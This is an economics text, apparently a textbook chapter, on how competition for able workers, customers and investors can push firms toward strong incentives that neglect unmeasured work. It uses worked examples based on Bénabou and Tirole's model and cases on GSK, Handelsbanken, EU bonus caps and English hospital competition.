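An employer may hesitate to weaken a strong bonus even when it is sure the bonus does more harm than good, because its best workers could leave for a rival that pays them more for each sale. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) show that whether this fear is justified depends mainly on whether employers can tell who their best workers are.

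### When firms can see ability

This invented example applies Bénabou and Tirole's model to a sales job, using the cost function from the earlier teacher example with *k* = 0.5. A salesperson puts effort *t*₁ into selling, which the firm measures without error, and *t*₂ into giving customers sound advice, which it can't measure. Each unit of either is worth $1,000 to the firm. Measured output is the salesperson's ability plus *t*₁. A fifth of salespeople are more able than the rest and sell $500 more for the same effort, which is an ability gap of 0.5.

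Without noise, the efficient commission rate is α = 0.50 for everyone, because ability adds to sales but does not change how a person should divide her effort. At that rate, each salesperson supplies 1.33 units of selling and 0.33 units of advice.

If many firms compete for workers, they end up paying them the full value of what they produce. For example, a less able worker produces $1,667 and receives a $1,000 salary plus $667 in commission. An able worker produces $2,167 and receives a $1,250 salary plus $917 in commission. The commission rate is the same for both, so competition affects only the salary.

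Suppose a rival offers able people a rate of 0.84. They would sell more and give less advice, and the joint surplus from each of them would fall by $78. Even if the rival paid out everything it earned, its job, after allowing for effort, would be worth $78 less to an able person than a job with balanced incentives. The balanced firm can always outbid the rival by raising the salary. This holds whatever rate rivals choose, so an employer that can recognize ability has no reason to copy them.

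### When ability is hidden

Now suppose only the workers know who is able. A less able person could apply for the job with the $1,250 salary. He would gain $250, and the firm would lose $250 on him.

The firm can discourage a less able worker from taking the contract meant for able workers by offering less salary and more commission in that contract. A dollar of salary is worth the same to everyone, but an extra percentage point of commission is worth $5 more to an able worker, because she sells $500 more than a less able one. Designing contracts so that workers of different ability choose different ones is called screening.

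The firm needs to raise α just far enough that a less able person gains nothing by taking the job meant for the able. At any α below 1, the firm keeps a share 1 − α of measured output, and competition forces it to return that share as salary. The able person's salary therefore includes (1 − α) times the ability gap, which a less able person could collect without having the ability. To put him off, the job must be unbalanced enough to cost him the same amount. In this example, moving α away from 0.50 lowers the surplus by (α − 0.5)²/1.5, so the rate has to satisfy

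(α − 0.5)²/1.5 = (1 − α) × ability gap

The solution is 0.84 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.71 for a gap of 0.1. Less able workers keep the efficient contract.

| | Less able | Able, gap of 0.1 | Able, gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Selling (*t*₁) | 1.33 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Advice (*t*₂) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Salary | $1,000 | $692 | $464 |
| Total commission | $667 | $1,214 | $1,931 |
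| Surplus lost per person | 0 | $29 | $78 |

At a gap of 0.5, able people give less than a third as much advice as they should. They earn $2,395, compared with $2,167 when firms can see their ability, but the extra effort leaves them $78 worse off overall. Firms make no profit in either case, so able people bear the whole loss.

If every task were measured, hidden ability would do no harm. The efficient rate would be 1, other workers would gain nothing by claiming the able person's salary, and firms would have no need to distort pay.

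Safelite's experience with piece rates supports the premise that strong incentives attract able people. Bénabou and Tirole also cite a survey by Lo, Ghosh and Lafontaine of 1,500 sales managers at large American manufacturers, in which better salespeople were more likely to work for firms with higher incentive rates.

Bénabou and Tirole give three reasons why ability stays hidden even after years on the job. Other employers see a person's record less clearly than the current one does, ability changes with age, health and interests, and each stage of a career calls for different skills, so a good trader may be a poor head of division. These reasons are more convincing for hiring than for keeping people. A firm that knows which of its own staff are good can raise their salaries to match an outside offer, but it has to guess about everyone it recruits.

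### Why one firm can't restore the balance

Suppose one firm goes back to a rate of 0.50 for its able workers. It has to offer them a salary of $1,172 to make the job as attractive as their present one. It would then earn $78 on each able worker it hired, the same as if ability were visible.

But the same offer is worth $172 more to a less able person than his current job. If the firm draws ten recruits from the market, two will be able and eight won't. It will gain about $157 on the two, lose about $1,372 on the eight, and end up about $1,200 worse off. It can't avoid the problem by offering a lower salary, because able workers would then stay in their current jobs.

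A reliable test of ability would solve the problem. In this example it would be worth up to $78 for each able person hired, or about $16 for each applicant if the firm has to test everyone.

The firm could also lower the rate for its more able workers slightly, from 0.84 to 0.83, and pay each less able worker an extra $5 to stay with their own contract. The better balance would add about $4.50 for each more able worker. If two workers in ten were more able, the firm would gain $9 and spend $40. If six in ten were, it would gain $27 and spend $20, so the change would be profitable.

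The result therefore requires that able workers make up no more than about 52 percent of the workforce at a gap of 0.5, and about 26 percent at a gap of 0.1. Above that limit, Bénabou and Tirole find no stable set of contracts, because some firm can always profit by offering a different contract. They set this case aside because they consider it implausible in a labor market, so their theory covers only occupations in which able workers are a minority.

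When one firm raises its commission rate to attract stars, its rivals end up with weaker staff unless they do the same. Because the first firm doesn't bear that loss, competition can push all of them above the rate that would be best for the industry and its workers together.

### How much competition is too much

A single employer has the opposite problem. It wants to hold down its able workers' pay, but they can take the contract meant for less able workers, so it lowers the commission in that contract to make it less attractive to them. With a gap of 0.5, it would offer able workers the efficient commission of 0.50 and less able workers about 0.41. The average loss per worker would be just under $5, compared with about $16 under perfect competition.

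In Bénabou and Tirole's model with this kind of cost function, total surplus is lower under competition than under a single employer if the unmeasured task is valuable enough, effort on one task makes effort on the other much harder, and the ability gap is not too large. Workers are still better off under competition, because a single employer keeps most of the surplus.

Between these extremes, Bénabou and Tirole place two firms at opposite ends of a line and vary how hard it is for workers to reach either one. When moving is very hard, each firm behaves like the only employer. As moving gets easier, the rate for less able workers rises until everyone has the efficient rate of 0.50. If moving becomes easier still, the rate for able workers climbs above 0.50. Total surplus therefore rises and then falls as competition increases. Throughout, the gap in well-being between able and less able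 workers widens and profits shrink.

Workers will also invest more in their skills when firms compete to hire them. This raises the best level of competition, but that level is still below perfect competition.

A wider ability gap can also lead to losses from neglected advice. If new technology raised the able salespeople's advantage from $100 to $500, they would sell $400 more for the same effort, but neglecting advice would reduce that gain by $49.

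Bénabou and Tirole propose a test of whether competition for workers has become so strong that it does harm. In their model, it has if performance pay accounts for a growing share of earnings inequality. They cite a study by Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent, which found that the share of American jobs with performance pay rose from 38 to 45 percent between the late 1970s and the 1990s. The spread of performance pay explained about a fifth of the growth in the variance of men's wages, and all of the growth above the 80th percentile. By this test, competition had become excessive near the top of the wage distribution.

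However, the test assumes that the model is right. Computers also made individual output cheaper to measure in those decades, which would be a good reason to tie pay more closely to it. Performance pay would then spread and widen inequality even if every firm's incentives were balanced.

### Why firms defer too little pay

Neglected work sometimes shows up later, as when a loan goes bad after four years. A bank could hold back part of a loan officer's pay for that long. Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to this case by letting the firm measure both tasks with some error and assuming workers dislike risk.

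Competition then pushes both rewards above their efficient levels, but usually by different amounts. Pay tied to a noisy long-run measure is a poor way to attract able people because it exposes them to a lot of risk. If able people also outperform others mainly in short-run results, firms will compete mostly through the annual bonus. Each firm would like to use more deferred pay, but would lose able workers to its rivals if it did.

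Effort on the long-run task can even fall although its reward has gone up. With the cost function used here, this happens if

able workers' advantage in the long-run task / their advantage in the short-run task < *k r s*₂ / (1 + *r s*₁)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the error variances of the short-run and long-run measures. Suppose *k* = 0.5, *rs*₁ = 0.25 and *rs*₂ = 2. The right-hand side is then 0.8. If an able banker brings in $500 more revenue this year than a colleague but adds only $200 more in long-run value, competition will lead her to spend less effort on the long run.

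If a bank deferred more pay while its rivals did not, it would have to compensate its bankers for the wait and the risk, and those with the best short-run figures would be the most willing to leave.

### When workers differ in conscience

The results change if everyone sells equally well but some workers care more about giving good advice. Bénabou and Tirole find that a single employer then sets too high a commission for the less conscientious workers, so that the others won't want their contract. Competition gives everyone the efficient rate. In a second version, conscientious workers have the same preferences as their colleagues but make the firm more productive in ways it can't record. No contract can separate the two groups, so everyone gets the efficient rate with or without competition.

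The argument for the first version seems incomplete. With the cost function used here, the efficient commission rate is 0.50 for both groups, but conscientious workers give more advice and are therefore worth more to the firm. Competing firms would offer them a higher salary, which less conscientious workers could also claim. Firms might then try to deter less conscientious workers with a commission below 0.50, which would hurt those workers more because they sell more. Competition for conscientious workers could therefore make incentives too weak.

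Neither version gives firms a reason to escalate their bonuses. Bénabou and Tirole also describe a model by Kosfeld and von Siemens in which some people cooperate only if their colleagues do. Workers sort into jobs with high bonuses and no cooperation, and jobs with weak incentives where people help one another. Firms offering the second kind of job can survive alongside firms offering the first, and even make a profit.

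An employer that wants to keep its incentives weak therefore needs to know which workers its rivals' bonuses attract. Losing people who would sell more even under its own contract hurts the employer, but it can accept losing those who sell more only because they skimp on advice.

### Bankers' pay before 2008

Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, described a mechanism much like the model's to the commission that investigated the financial crisis. He said each bank saw others paying this way and feared that its employees would leave if it didn't. He also guessed that managing risk had become less important at many firms.

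Bénabou and Tirole cite Mihir Desai's account of how Wall Street's investment banks responded when hedge funds and private equity firms were hiring away their best people. The banks traded more on their own account and gave some traders a share of the profits. Between 1998 and 2006, trading on their own account grew from under 20 percent of revenue at the major investment banks to 45 percent. An independent review of Barclays, which its board commissioned after a series of scandals, also traced part of the bank's pay problems to hiring the best talent in a very competitive market.

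Weill had an obvious interest in blaming the market for a practice he had taken part in. Better evidence comes from Cuñat and Guadalupe, who studied two deregulations in American banking and finance. As competition increased, variable pay rose and became more sensitive to performance, while fixed pay fell. The screening model predicts this pattern, as the salaries in the example show.

The one-task theory also predicts a shift from fixed pay to incentive pay. If deregulation lets a good manager run a larger bank, her effort is worth more, so her best contract has stronger incentives and a smaller fixed salary. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether the banks' own long-run results suffered. The heavy losses of 2008 suggest that they did, but cheap borrowing and the expectation of public rescue also encouraged banks to take risks. The pay data fit the multitask theory but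 don't show how much of the damage came from competition for staff.

### GSK's attempt to go it alone

In 2011 GSK, a British drugmaker, stopped basing its American sales representatives' pay on the number of prescriptions they generated, a step that an employer in the model can't profitably take. GSK (2013) then announced that it would remove individual sales targets worldwide by early 2015 and reward representatives for technical knowledge, quality of service and the performance of the whole business. The company said its experience in the United States suggested much better customer satisfaction.

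GSK was acting partly under legal obligation. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion over unlawful promotion of drugs and other charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. A five-year agreement that came with the settlement required GSK to stop paying its American sales force for meeting territorial sales goals, according to Policy & Medicine's *GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) Settlement and Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2012). During those years, GSK could not have gone back to paying its American sales force this way even if it was losing its best people.

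In May 2019, after the five years ended, the company partly reversed the policy. It brought back individual sales targets for representatives selling specialty medicines, such as cancer drugs, starting in the United States, Britain and Canada. Reuters' *GSK to change incentives for sales representatives* (2019) called the change a cautious return to performance-based bonuses.

GSK's stated reasons match the theory closely. The company said that it was still the only one to have made such a broad shift, that its peers had kept individual targets, and that drug companies competed hard for people in specialty care. It wanted to attract and retain the best sales staff. Bloomberg's *Glaxo Changes How It Pays Sales Reps as Drugmaker Bets on Cancer* (2019) also reported that few drugmakers had followed the 2011 policy.

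GSK also limited the change to the jobs where screening should matter most. Selling specialty medicines takes unusual expertise, so the gap between a good representative and an average one is probably large. About a fifth of the global sales force was due to move to individual targets. Representatives for vaccines and ordinary prescriptions kept group targets, though for smaller groups than before. Variable pay remained capped and made up a quarter of total pay, but GSK raised the cap in specialty care.

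Even so, the case is weaker evidence than it looks. GSK had a new chief executive who was trying to increase growth, and stronger sales incentives are an obvious way to do that whether or not anyone is leaving. The announcement contained no figures on departures or failed hires. Retaining talent is also an easier reason to give the public than wanting representatives to sell harder, particularly for a company with GSK's record.

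GSK combined the new targets with other remedies for diverted effort. Representatives had to pass ethics training and meet standards of conduct before they received any variable pay, and the company planned to make spot checks and monitor sales data for signs of abuse. If such checks work, a firm can match its rivals' incentives without causing as much neglected or improper work.

### Handelsbanken's fixed salaries

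Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank, still pays its staff mainly fixed salaries. In its 2025 annual report, it says that it has no volume targets, centrally set sales targets or bonuses, and that it judges itself by customer satisfaction, cost efficiency and profitability.

Handelsbanken does have a profit-sharing scheme called Oktogonen, which its *Remuneration to executive officers* classifies as variable pay. Contributions depend on the bank's profitability and the board's assessment of its performance. Senior executives take part on the same terms as everyone else, according to the bank's *Remuneration Report 2025*. Payments are not guaranteed. Wass (2021) reported that the bank had resumed them after an interruption, with 213 million kronor for 2020.

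A profit-sharing scheme like Oktogonen rewards individual sales far less than a commission does. If a bank with 10,000 employees shared all its profit equally among them, an employee who added $10,000 to that profit would get $1 of it. Oktogonen therefore gives employees very little reason to push products on customers, and top salespeople very little reason to choose Handelsbanken.

Other Nordic banks do use individual incentives, at least at the top. Nordea's *Remuneration components* describes a 2023 bonus plan for its leadership team with targets for the group, the business unit and the individual. That comparison doesn't cover branch staff, who are most likely to sell a customer something unsuitable.

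The model allows several ways for Handelsbanken to keep its policy and stay in business among such rivals. The bank takes a long-term view of employment, which gives it time to learn who is good, and it says that pay must be on market terms, so it can reward visible ability through salary. It may also attract people who prefer advising customers to selling, or the ability gap in branch banking may be small. In the example, a firm that insisted on a rate of 0.50 for everyone and offered enough salary to attract stars would lose an average of about $11 per recruit with an ability gap of 0.1, compared with about $122 with a gap of 0.5. Some other advantage could easily cover the smaller loss.

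### Limits that bind every rival

If no firm can weaken its incentives alone, a law could weaken them for all. In the example, suppose a regulator forbids any commission rate above 0.50. Firms can no longer use commission to separate able workers from the rest, so they all offer every worker the same contract, with a rate of 0.50 and a salary of $1,050, which reflects average ability. Every worker again gives 0.33 units of advice. The surplus rises by an average of $16 per worker, the full amount lost to competition.

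In this example, the less able workers gain $50 each from the cap and the able lose about $122, although Bénabou and Tirole write that both kinds of worker gain from such a cap. The condition that the able be few implies that some workers must lose, because if a set of contracts could make everyone better off without a loss to the firm, a firm would already be offering it. The cap raises the total, but the best-paid workers have good reason to oppose it and to move somewhere without one.

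Firms may also attract able workers in other ways. Bénabou and Tirole mention seats on other companies' boards, private practice for doctors, consulting for academics, weaker clawbacks and easier terms for leaving. Suppose a perk that costs the firm $1 is worth 80 cents to an able worker and 60 cents to anyone else. Without a cap, firms don't use the perk because commission is a cheaper way to screen workers. With the cap at 0.50, each able worker receives perks that cost the firm $625, of which $125 is wasted. The cap does harm because this waste exceeds the $78 lost under the strong commission.

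If the perk were worth more than 75 cents to the less able, it would separate the two groups too poorly for firms to offer it, and the cap would work. A regulator therefore has to know what firms will offer instead. Letting staff do outside work would be an especially bad substitute, because under the 1991 theory, firms should restrict it in the jobs where performance is hard to measure.

If firms can relabel commission as salary, the regulator can only limit total pay, and the same problem with perks arises. Bénabou and Tirole are more confident about a small tax on all earnings. It reduces what a less able worker could gain by taking the contract meant for an abler one, so firms have less need to screen. The tax also weakens incentives, but moving them slightly away from their efficient level hardly reduces efficiency.

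### The European cap on bankers' bonuses

In 2014, the European Union capped bankers' bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed (Freshfields, *PRA and FCA remove bankers' bonus cap*). The cap limits the ratio of bonus to fixed pay rather than the commission rate, but it would have a similar effect in the example. The star's $1,931 of commission on a salary of $464 would break either limit, while the balanced contract, with $917 of commission on a salary of $1,050, would satisfy both.

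Britain kept the cap after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises their behavior, removed it on 31 October 2023. They explained that the cap had not limited total pay and had pushed up salaries and allowances. In the model, a cap is supposed to raise fixed pay, because firms still compete for staff but no longer do so through bonuses.

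The regulators objected to the bonus cap for reasons that the basic model leaves out. A bank can't easily cut salaries in a bad year, and unlike bonuses, it can't take them back when misconduct or losses come to light later. According to the FCA's *PS23/15* (2023), a main aim of removing the cap was to make a larger share of pay subject to reduction or recovery.

A bonus cap limits how much pay a bank can defer and later withhold. Suppose a banker earns £1 million in total. Under a one-to-one cap, her bonus can't exceed her fixed pay, so it is at most £500,000. If the bank defers 60 percent of that, £300,000 remains at risk for some years. With a bonus of £800,000, the amount at risk would be £480,000, but she would also have a stronger reason to raise this year's figures. Which arrangement is safer depends on how much of the harm appears before the bank has paid the deferred part, and on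 whether the bank would then withhold it.

Britain kept its rules on deferral. Banks must defer at least 40 percent of covered staff's variable pay for at least four years, and at least 60 percent for some senior staff and anyone whose variable pay is £500,000 or more. At least half of variable pay must be in shares or other non-cash instruments, and banks must be able to cut it before payment and reclaim it afterwards. These rules address a problem of coordination, since each bank would like to defer more but would risk losing staff if it did so alone. They also prevent banks from competing for sought-after staff by offering softer clawbacks, one of the substitutes that could undermine a cap.

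The evidence the PRA and FCA cite is about the structure of pay, so it can't show whether bankers made better decisions under the cap. The regulators also had reasons for removing the cap that were unrelated to the balance of incentives. They pointed out that leading financial centers outside the EU don't routinely impose one, and that the cap had made it harder for staff to move between countries.

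No national cap covers every firm that competes to hire bankers. Banks in London compete with banks in New York, and the British cap did not apply to every kind of investment firm. In Desai's account, the upward pressure on bank pay before 2008 came from hedge funds and private equity firms. A cap on banks alone would have left those firms free to keep raising pay.

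## Keeping up unmeasured quality when customers and investors see only the measure

Even a firm that could recruit everyone it wanted on fixed salaries would have to sell what they produce. Customers judge it by what they can see, such as price, speed or a published score, and investors judge it by reported earnings. If maintaining hidden quality takes time or money that could improve these measures, the firm may lose business to a rival that neglects that quality.

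### The market as principal

Suppose a clinic makes $200 on each patient. If it has few rivals, a unit of visible quality, such as a shorter wait, attracts one more patient and earns $200. If it has many rivals, the same improvement attracts four patients and earns $800. With money in thousands of dollars, the clinic faces an α of 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second:

α = profit per customer × customers gained from one more unit of visible quality

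Customers can't see unmeasured quality, so it doesn't attract them and earns the clinic nothing. This puts the clinic in the same position as the teacher with a test bonus, with its customers collectively acting as the principal. This is an inference from the 1991 theory, in which a single principal chooses α, the strength of the incentive. No one chooses α in a market, so it may be far from the best value.

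The clinic can still decide how much of the market's incentive to pass on to its staff. Suppose each worker has the cost function from the teacher example with *k* = 0.5, and the market's α is 0.8. If the clinic passes on the whole incentive, each worker supplies 1.73 units of visible quality and 0.13 of hidden quality, as in that example. On a fixed salary, each worker supplies 0.67 units of both. Fixed salaries lose the clinic $853 per worker in profit from patients who go elsewhere, but save it $427 in pay because the work is easier. Protecting hidden quality therefore costs the clinic a net $427 per worker.

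With few rivals and an α of 0.2, the same policy would cost only $27. The cost rises with the square of α, so it grows quickly as customers become more responsive. The clinic facing an α of 0.8 could give up less money by passing on half the incentive, which would cost it $107 per worker and recover half of the lost hidden quality.

Suppose patients only move between clinics. If all the clinics switched to fixed salaries together, none would lose patients and each would save $427 per worker. Patients would be no worse off if they valued a unit of hidden quality at least twice as much as a unit of visible quality. But once all the clinics had switched, each would gain by going back to strong incentives.

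As in the teacher's case, hidden quality can be lost only if someone supplies it without a reward. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) allow for this in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, where they model a hospital whose managers and staff care about quality and short waits beyond their effect on profit.

### When buyers see prices better than quality

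David Dranove and Mark Satterthwaite analyzed a similar problem in *Monopolistic Competition When Price and Quality Are Imperfectly Observable* (1992). In their model, buyers observe both price and quality with some error. If buyers get better information about price but not quality, sellers compete harder on price and may cut quality so much that the market as a whole works less well.

A simplified version leaves out the errors and uses two elasticities. The price elasticity is the percentage of customers a firm loses when it raises its price by 1 percent, and the quality elasticity is the percentage it gains when it spends 1 percent more on quality. The quality elasticity is higher when buyers see quality more clearly.

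A firm that sets its own price does best when its profit per customer, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by the price elasticity. It should keep adding quality until the last 1 percent of spending costs as much as the new customers bring in, which happens when spending on quality per customer equals the quality elasticity times the profit per customer. Together these conditions give

spending on quality / price = quality elasticity / price elasticity

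Suppose more competition raises the price elasticity from 2 to 4, but the quality elasticity only from 0.4 to 0.5 because buyers can hardly judge quality. The share of the price spent on quality then falls from 20 to 12.5 percent.

If a regulator fixes the price, firms can compete only on quality. Spending on quality still equals the quality elasticity times the profit per customer, so firms offer higher quality when customers respond more to it, as long as they make a profit on those customers.

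But fixed prices don't fully protect hidden quality. Suppose a hospital has $1,000 per patient to divide between profit, visible quality and hidden quality, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5 for visible quality and 0.1 for hidden quality. It spends $313 on visible quality and $63 on hidden quality. If the elasticity for visible quality rises to 1, it spends $476 and $48. The extra spending on visible quality reduces the profit per patient, so the hospital gains less from attracting patients through hidden quality.

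### English hospitals in the 1990s

From 1991, health authorities in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) stopped running hospitals and began buying care from them. Public hospitals became separate organizations that competed for contracts. The contracts specified prices and volumes, and waiting times were generally the only aspect of quality they covered, as Propper (2018), in *Competition in health care*, explains. Buyers had little else to go on. Death rates for individual hospitals were not public in any form until 1999, according to Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*

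Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, studied how this market affected care between 1991 and 1999. An earlier version (2003) describes three measures of competition, each related to the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive. The government introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. The researchers could therefore check whether hospitals with many neighbors diverged from isolated ones while competition was being promoted. Lasting differences between city and country hospitals can't explain a gap that widens and narrows with the policy.

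The researchers measured hidden quality by deaths after heart attacks. Ambulances generally take these patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so a hospital gains no business by treating them well.

Competition reduced waiting times, but death rates from heart attacks were higher where hospitals faced more competition. The gap between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition most strongly. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than canceled the reduction from better medical technology. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) describe the result as a slower decline in competitive areas rather than a rise, so something besides technology may also have lowered death rates.

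Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals in competitive markets cut quality that buyers couldn't observe in order to improve waiting times, which buyers could observe. Multitask theory predicts this, and the evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of areas because competition was introduced and later removed.

This is still not direct evidence of effort diversion, because nobody recorded how managers and doctors reallocated money or attention. The 2003 version also notes that hospitals may have improved the treatments they competed on by enough to raise overall quality.

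The size of the effect is also puzzling, because people who studied the market closely thought it hardly worked. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, quote one such evaluation, which found little measurable change and attributed this to weak incentives and strong constraints. Hospitals could not keep any surplus, so they had little reason to seek more patients. In the home contractor model, even a tiny reward makes the contractor stop taking care, but effort spent on waiting lists and effort spent on heart-attack wards are unlikely to be such perfect substitutes.

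### Fixed prices and patient choice after 2006

England brought competition back in the 2000s under different rules. The government set a fixed price for each procedure, and from 2006 family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of four or five hospitals. In 2007, a public website began publishing information about hospital quality.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. They measured competition with a concentration index, the sum of the squared hospital shares of patients. The index is 1 if one hospital treats everyone and 0.25 if four hospitals have equal shares. Good hospitals attract patients from farther away, which can change the index. To avoid confusing quality with competition, they calculated expected shares from factors such as distance and patients' characteristics.

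This time, more competition was associated with fewer deaths. A 10 percent fall in concentration reduced heart-attack deaths by 2.46 percent, or about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2 percent. Deaths from all causes also fell, though by less, and patients went home sooner, with no rise in spending. The same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, showed no effect. The NBER summary, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, puts the benefit at 3,354 life years, worth £227 million a year, while Bevan and Skellern give about 4,800 life years a year for the same research.

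The heart-attack estimate depends heavily on adjustments for patients, staff and local health. Without them, it is less than half as large and could be due to chance. A national program to improve heart care was also under way and could have affected the estimate. Gaynor and colleagues answer this concern well, since the estimate for deaths from all causes barely changes when they leave out heart attacks.

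But Moscelli and colleagues, who followed individual patients from 2002 to 2010, found no statistically significant effect on heart-attack deaths. They did find that the reform reduced deaths after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average death rate of 3.5 percent. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.22 points, so the true effect could be very small.

All these patients were emergencies, but hospitals compete for planned treatment. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani therefore looked at planned hip replacements, knee replacements and heart bypasses. They measured quality mainly by emergency readmissions within 28 days.

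For a hospital with the average number of rivals, the reform raised such readmissions by about a tenth for hips (0.57 percentage points, from 5.72 percent) and about a sixth for knees (0.30 points, from 1.9 percent). Waiting times also grew in hospitals with more rivals. The reform had no effect on the quality of bypasses.

Moscelli and colleagues suspect that the fixed prices were too low. By their rough calculation, hospitals lost more on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass. In the formula for the market's α, a loss on each patient makes α negative, and the more responsive patients are, the more negative it becomes. A hospital that can't raise its price or openly turn patients away can limit its losses by becoming less attractive. Employers almost never choose a negative α, but a regulator can create one by accident if it sets prices below hospitals' costs.

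A negative rate for one task should increase effort on its substitutes. Deaths among emergency hip-fracture patients did fall, and the same departments, often with the same staff, treat these patients and perform planned hip replacements. Moscelli and colleagues take this as a sign of effort diversion. Here, though, effort seems to have moved away from planned patients, for whom hospitals were competing, and toward emergency patients, who had no choice of hospital.

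### Fixed prices or better information

The two reforms show that competition doesn't always reduce hidden quality. In *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, Propper links the difference between them to Dranove and Satterthwaite's model. In the 1990s buyers could compare prices and waiting times but not clinical results, while in the 2000s they knew more about quality and no longer had to weigh it against price.

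That explanation fits, but the evidence can't show that fixed prices made the difference. Between the two periods, the government also gave patients a choice of hospital, published more information, let successful hospitals keep their surpluses and encouraged private clinics to enter the market. Propper (2018) acknowledges that researchers can't yet say how much each part contributed. One study she cites isolated the new payment system by looking at the years before patients had a choice. It found shorter stays and more same-day treatment, which are more relevant to cost than to hidden quality.

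NHS budgets also grew by about 5 percent a year in the 2000s, after limited growth during the first reform. A hospital with a growing budget can shorten its waiting list without taking money from its emergency ward.

Better information can't explain everything either, because heart-attack patients still did not choose their hospital. For their care to improve, competition for planned treatment must have had benefits elsewhere in the hospital, possibly through better management. Bevan and Skellern describe a study by Bloom and colleagues in which one extra rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and cut heart-attack deaths by 9.5 percent. Planned and emergency care can be complements if a hospital responds to competition by improving its management, but they are substitutes if it moves a fixed budget from one to the other.

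Good results in one part of a hospital are weak evidence of quality in the rest. Bevan and Skellern found no significant relationship between English hospitals' overall death rates and the improvements that patients reported after hernia and hip operations. So a fall in heart-attack deaths doesn't show that competition improved the operations patients were choosing between.

### Investors who see only current earnings

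A firm can satisfy its customers and still be under pressure to neglect hidden work, because investors see this year's earnings more clearly than they see maintenance, training or research. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers may sacrifice long-term value even when investors understand that they are doing so.

In an invented example, a manager can put off useful spending to raise this year's earnings by *b* million dollars. This costs the firm *b* + *b*²/20 million dollars later, a net loss of *b*²/20 million dollars. Investors can't see *b*. They value the firm $3 higher for each extra dollar of earnings, because high earnings usually continue. The manager puts 20 percent weight on today's share price and 80 percent on the firm's true long-run value.

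Borrowing another $1 million of earnings gains her 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 through the share price and costs her 0.8 × *b*/10 through long-run value. She therefore borrows until *b* = 7.5, which wastes $2.8 million. Investors can work this out, so they subtract $7.5 million from reported earnings before valuing the firm, and the share price is correct.

The manager still can't stop, because if she borrowed nothing, investors would subtract the $7.5 million anyway and undervalue the firm by $22.5 million. Saving the $2.8 million would not make up for that, given the weight she puts on the share price. A promise to stop wouldn't help, because every manager would make the same promise and investors could not check it. In the terms of the multitask theory, current earnings are the measured task and α comes from the share price.

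Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Eighty percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project to do so, even at a small sacrifice in value. The survey recorded only what executives said they would do, and their answers are consistent with both Stein's explanation and a simpler one, that executives believe they can fool investors.

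Privately held firms offer a comparison because they have no daily share price to protect. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found that American listed firms invested less than similar private firms and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model would predict.

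However, firms choose whether to list, and private owners may invest too much because nobody restrains them. Gilje and Taillard (2016) found the opposite in American natural gas, where private producers responded less to new opportunities than listed ones did, apparently because they had more trouble raising capital. Private ownership can remove share-price pressure, but it may leave the firm short of money for long-term work.

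### When one firm can hold out

A firm can keep up hidden quality while its rivals cut theirs if it finds a way to earn something from that quality or can afford to lose some business.

Hidden quality can be maintained even if it earns less than visible quality. In the clinic example, a return of $400 per unit is enough to keep hidden quality at its fixed-salary level, even though visible quality earns $800. In general, the return must be at least *k* times the market's α, so it can be lower where the two kinds of work compete only weakly.

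A firm that neglects hidden quality can lose customers once the effects appear. In the example, at an interest rate of 10 percent, a later loss of $800 per unit is enough to make the firm keep up hidden quality if the loss comes within about seven years. Deaths after heart bypasses usually become known much sooner. Propper (2018) cites a study by Gaynor and colleagues in which hospitals under more competitive pressure after 2006 raised the quality of their heart surgery, but also one by Moscelli and colleagues that found no effect on deaths among similar patients. So even where harm becomes known quickly, the evidence that this protects quality is mixed.

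Repeat buyers can learn what a single purchase doesn't reveal, but their knowledge protects quality only if the seller makes money on serving them. A patient may have only one hip replaced, but an English family practice sends about six patients a year for the operation, and its doctors can compare experiences with other practices. According to Moscelli and colleagues, patients were less likely to choose hospitals with high readmission rates, and this response grew stronger after the 2006 reform. Yet the quality of hip replacements fell in hospitals with more rivals.

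A warranty makes the seller pay for hidden faults that the buyer can trace, much as Safelite charged its installers for broken windshields. Inspection can cover work whose faults are harder to trace. Moscelli and colleagues cite research by Chou and colleagues which found that published report cards for heart bypass surgery reduced deaths among the more severely ill patients in competitive areas. But the inspector has to look at the right things. English hospitals could win more independence mainly by managing their finances well and cutting waiting times, which were already the easiest to see.

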